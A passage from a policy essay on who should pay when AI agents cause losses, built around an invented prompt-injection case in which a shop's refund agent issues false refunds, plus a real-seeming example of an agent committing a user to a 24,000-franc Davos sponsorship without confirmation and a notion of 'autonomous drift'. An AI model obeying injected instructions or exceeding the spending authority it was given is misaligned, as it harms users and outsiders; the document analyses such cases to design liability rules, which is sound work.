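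*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) defends proportionate shares but changes who has to prove them. It cites US law on toxic waste cleanup as a model, under which each contributor pays its share and has to produce the evidence if it disputes the amount. Moving the burden makes sense for agents, because the companies have the logs and the pottery does not. The paper's proposal to measure each share by how far that party's intent shaped the harmful output is less convincing, because all four parties in the pottery's case failed through omission.

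### When one developer's agent calls another's

In the pottery's case, the software firm at least knew that its support agent would use the payment company's agent. Srinivasan wants legislators to specify how developers should share liability when an agent itself chose which other agents to use, and offers three options: joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent (the agent that assigns the work) is primarily responsible.

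The presumption would give the pottery an obvious defendant, the software firm. The firm could rebut it, for example by showing that its agent had asked the payment company's agent to verify the card and received a false confirmation. The presumption would also encourage developers to limit which outside agents their own agents may call. But if a small firm developed the orchestrating agent and a large one developed the specialist agent, the first claim would fall on the party less able to pay. A legislature could reduce that problem by combining the presumption with joint liability.

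A rebuttable presumption is fair only if the evidence to rebut it exists. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a record of each handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity traceable to its developer, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes.

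Some of this infrastructure already exists. NIST has made agent identity a research priority, and the OpenTelemetry project has published a common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls. No law yet requires developers to use this infrastructure across company boundaries.

### What the user asked for and what the agent did

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from the relationship between the user and the agent. He would have courts examine the log and find the step where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. He distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

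- In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the agent divide the work. Either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it.
- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with one that nobody approved.

His main example of collaborative planning is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the man slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that amount, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

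Yao compares the agent's user to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability should therefore fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending limit or a confirmation step, unless the user knowingly gave it unrestricted control over payments.

A court would classify a harmful step by asking whether a person set a goal, whether the logged steps connect that goal to the harm, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders.

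Yao applies a rule from employment law to drift. An employer is not liable for what an employee does after abandoning work for a private errand, so a user should not be liable when an agent abandons the user's goal. In employment law, though, the employee then has to pay. Because an agent cannot pay, Yao makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design. There may be good reasons for that, but they come from product law, not the rule about errands.

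Prompt injection is hard to place in these categories because it involves a third party. A court could describe the false refunds as a bad way of pursuing the shop's goal, which was to handle refund requests. The software firm would then be the main defendant, and the shop might share the cost for giving the agent such a broad credential. Or the court could say that the fraudster's goal had replaced the shop's, which would free the shop of all liability. Yao tends to group the developer, tool provider and deployer together, so his method is better at separating users from companies than at dividing a loss among the companies.

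The company most likely to be liable usually also controls the logs. Yao therefore argues that courts should treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and make the company that kept them prove its case. He would also require developers to build confirmation steps for high-risk actions, show how certain the agent's advice is, and check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. He acknowledges that nobody has tested how well this would work, and that users may habitually approve everything.

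### People who chose the agent and people who did not

Herbosch distinguishes between victims who chose to rely on an AI system and those who did not, rather than between defendants. A doctor who uses an AI system to read scans has chosen to rely on it, and can check the results or stop using it. The patient can do neither and may not know the system exists.

Herbosch supports holding the developer strictly liable to people who chose to rely on an agent, especially when the system is complex, with a reduction if the person was careless. His reason is that even the developer cannot fully predict what an agent will do. If people knew everything about the agent's weaknesses, there would be a case for no liability, because they could decide how far to trust it and bearing their own losses would make them careful. The more the developer has told its customers, the more care they should take, which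 gives the developer a good reason to publish clear warnings.

He would let outsiders claim against both the developer and the deployer, because bearing the loss cannot make outsiders more careful. The developer would be strictly liable, but a court would judge the deployer by what it knew and the circumstances in which it used the agent. In the invented case, the pottery could sue both the software firm and the shop. If the shop had also lost money, it could claim from the software firm, but would recover less because it had used such a broad credential.

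Full liability could discourage useful systems whose benefits go mostly to other people. A self-driving car that prevents accidents, for instance, helps many people who never paid for it. Herbosch suggests insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the losses in such cases. A refund agent's benefits go mainly to the shop and its customers, so the case for subsidizing it would be weak.

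For simplicity, he treats everyone upstream of the deployer as one developer, but says the same principles would apply if they were separate. By those principles, the software firm is a voluntary user of the library. It would have a claim against the publisher, but the claim would be weaker if the documentation had warned the firm that tools run without approval.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) proposes a simpler rule for when outsiders are harmed. He argues that an organisation should answer for its AI agent as it would for a human one, since otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing employees with software. Under this rule, the pottery would get its £100,000 from the shop without having to learn who wrote the library. The shop did not write the software and could not have fixed it, but it chose its suppliers and could try to recover the money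 from them.

### Unpaid maintainers

All of these rules are harder to defend if the library's publisher is a volunteer. If a free library runs in a million places, and each installation has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a £100,000 loss for which the library is to blame, the expected cost is £100,000 a year. A company with 5,000 paying customers could cover that by charging each of them an extra £20 a year. A volunteer has no customers to charge, and would struggle to buy insurance against the actions of an unknown number of strangers using the library for unknown purposes. Many volunteers would stop publishing, and companies that rely on their work would lose free software and the security fixes that come with it.

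The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, called for liability rules to cover non-commercial open-source AI as well as commercial systems (Fernandez, 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*). A victim's loss is just as large when the software was free. But making a volunteer liable does little for a victim if the volunteer cannot pay, and the company that built a product on the library is usually better able to compensate them.

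Commercial hosts could bear the duties instead. An agent platform's operator earns money from its customers and controls the software it runs for them, so it could reasonably answer for a library in that software that volunteers wrote. But when developers run a free library on their own machines, there would be no commercial host to hold responsible.

A duty to avoid unsafe defaults would fill some of that gap, and a publisher could meet it without knowing anything about how others deploy its code. Liability for an unsafe default seems fair for a company that gives away a library to attract customers to its paid platform. Requiring volunteers to describe the default clearly and publish known flaws would be more proportionate than making them pay damages. Courts would still have to decide which defaults are unsafe, and a volunteer could not afford many such lawsuits.

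### Who would pay the pottery?

The table again assumes that the library's publisher is a company. The last column matters because the software firm is the most obvious defendant and probably the smallest of the four companies.

| Rule | Who pays the £100,000 | If the software firm is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention, with one payer | Software firm | The pottery gets nothing |
| Negligence with separate shares | All four, according to fault | The pottery gets £60,000 |
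| Strict liability for defective products | Software firm; also the publisher if its default was defective | The publisher pays if its default was defective |
| Joint liability | Any of the four, which then recovers from the others | The other three cover the whole loss |
| Srinivasan's presumption | Software firm, unless it can rebut the presumption | Depends on whether the others remain liable |
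| Yao's interaction test | Mainly the software firm; the shop may share the cost | The pottery gets whatever the shop or another supplier owes |
| Herbosch's rule for outsiders | Software firm and shop | The pottery can claim from the shop if the shop was careless |
| Schneier's employer rule | Shop | The shop still pays |

The software firm pays something under every rule except Schneier's, and under his the shop may still try to recover the money from the firm. The publisher is certain to contribute only if the court divides the loss by fault. So a legislature that wanted framework providers to choose safer defaults would need to either make them share the loss or create a specific duty about defaults.

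### Insurance and certification

Insurance could pay the pottery even if the software firm could not. Until recently, many business policies covered AI losses because they did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", and some are ending it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG4047, removes a general liability policy's cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

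*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that several large insurers have filed their own AI exclusions and that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August and found no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026), so customers may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

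Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they rely on most customers not having the same accident at once. Lyons explains that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. A flaw in a popular agent framework could do that. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses among six conditions for insuring a risk, and places some AI risks outside private insurance.

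Exclusions also keep insurers from collecting the loss data they need to learn how to price AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore calls for policies that cover AI explicitly. Some now exist, and Yao cites one that Munich Re's HSB introduced for small companies in March 2026.

Certification could make insurance for AI agents easier to price. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before they receive a certificate. Providers would answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, while customers would answer for knowingly overriding warnings. Yao proposes lower premiums for agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk actions and keep reliable records.

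Certifying a library would reveal little about the products developers build with it, since they can change the defaults and add tools. Insurers would have to inspect the finished agent too. If the software firm's insurer had asked to see the card check before setting a premium, the firm would probably have noticed that it had not written one.
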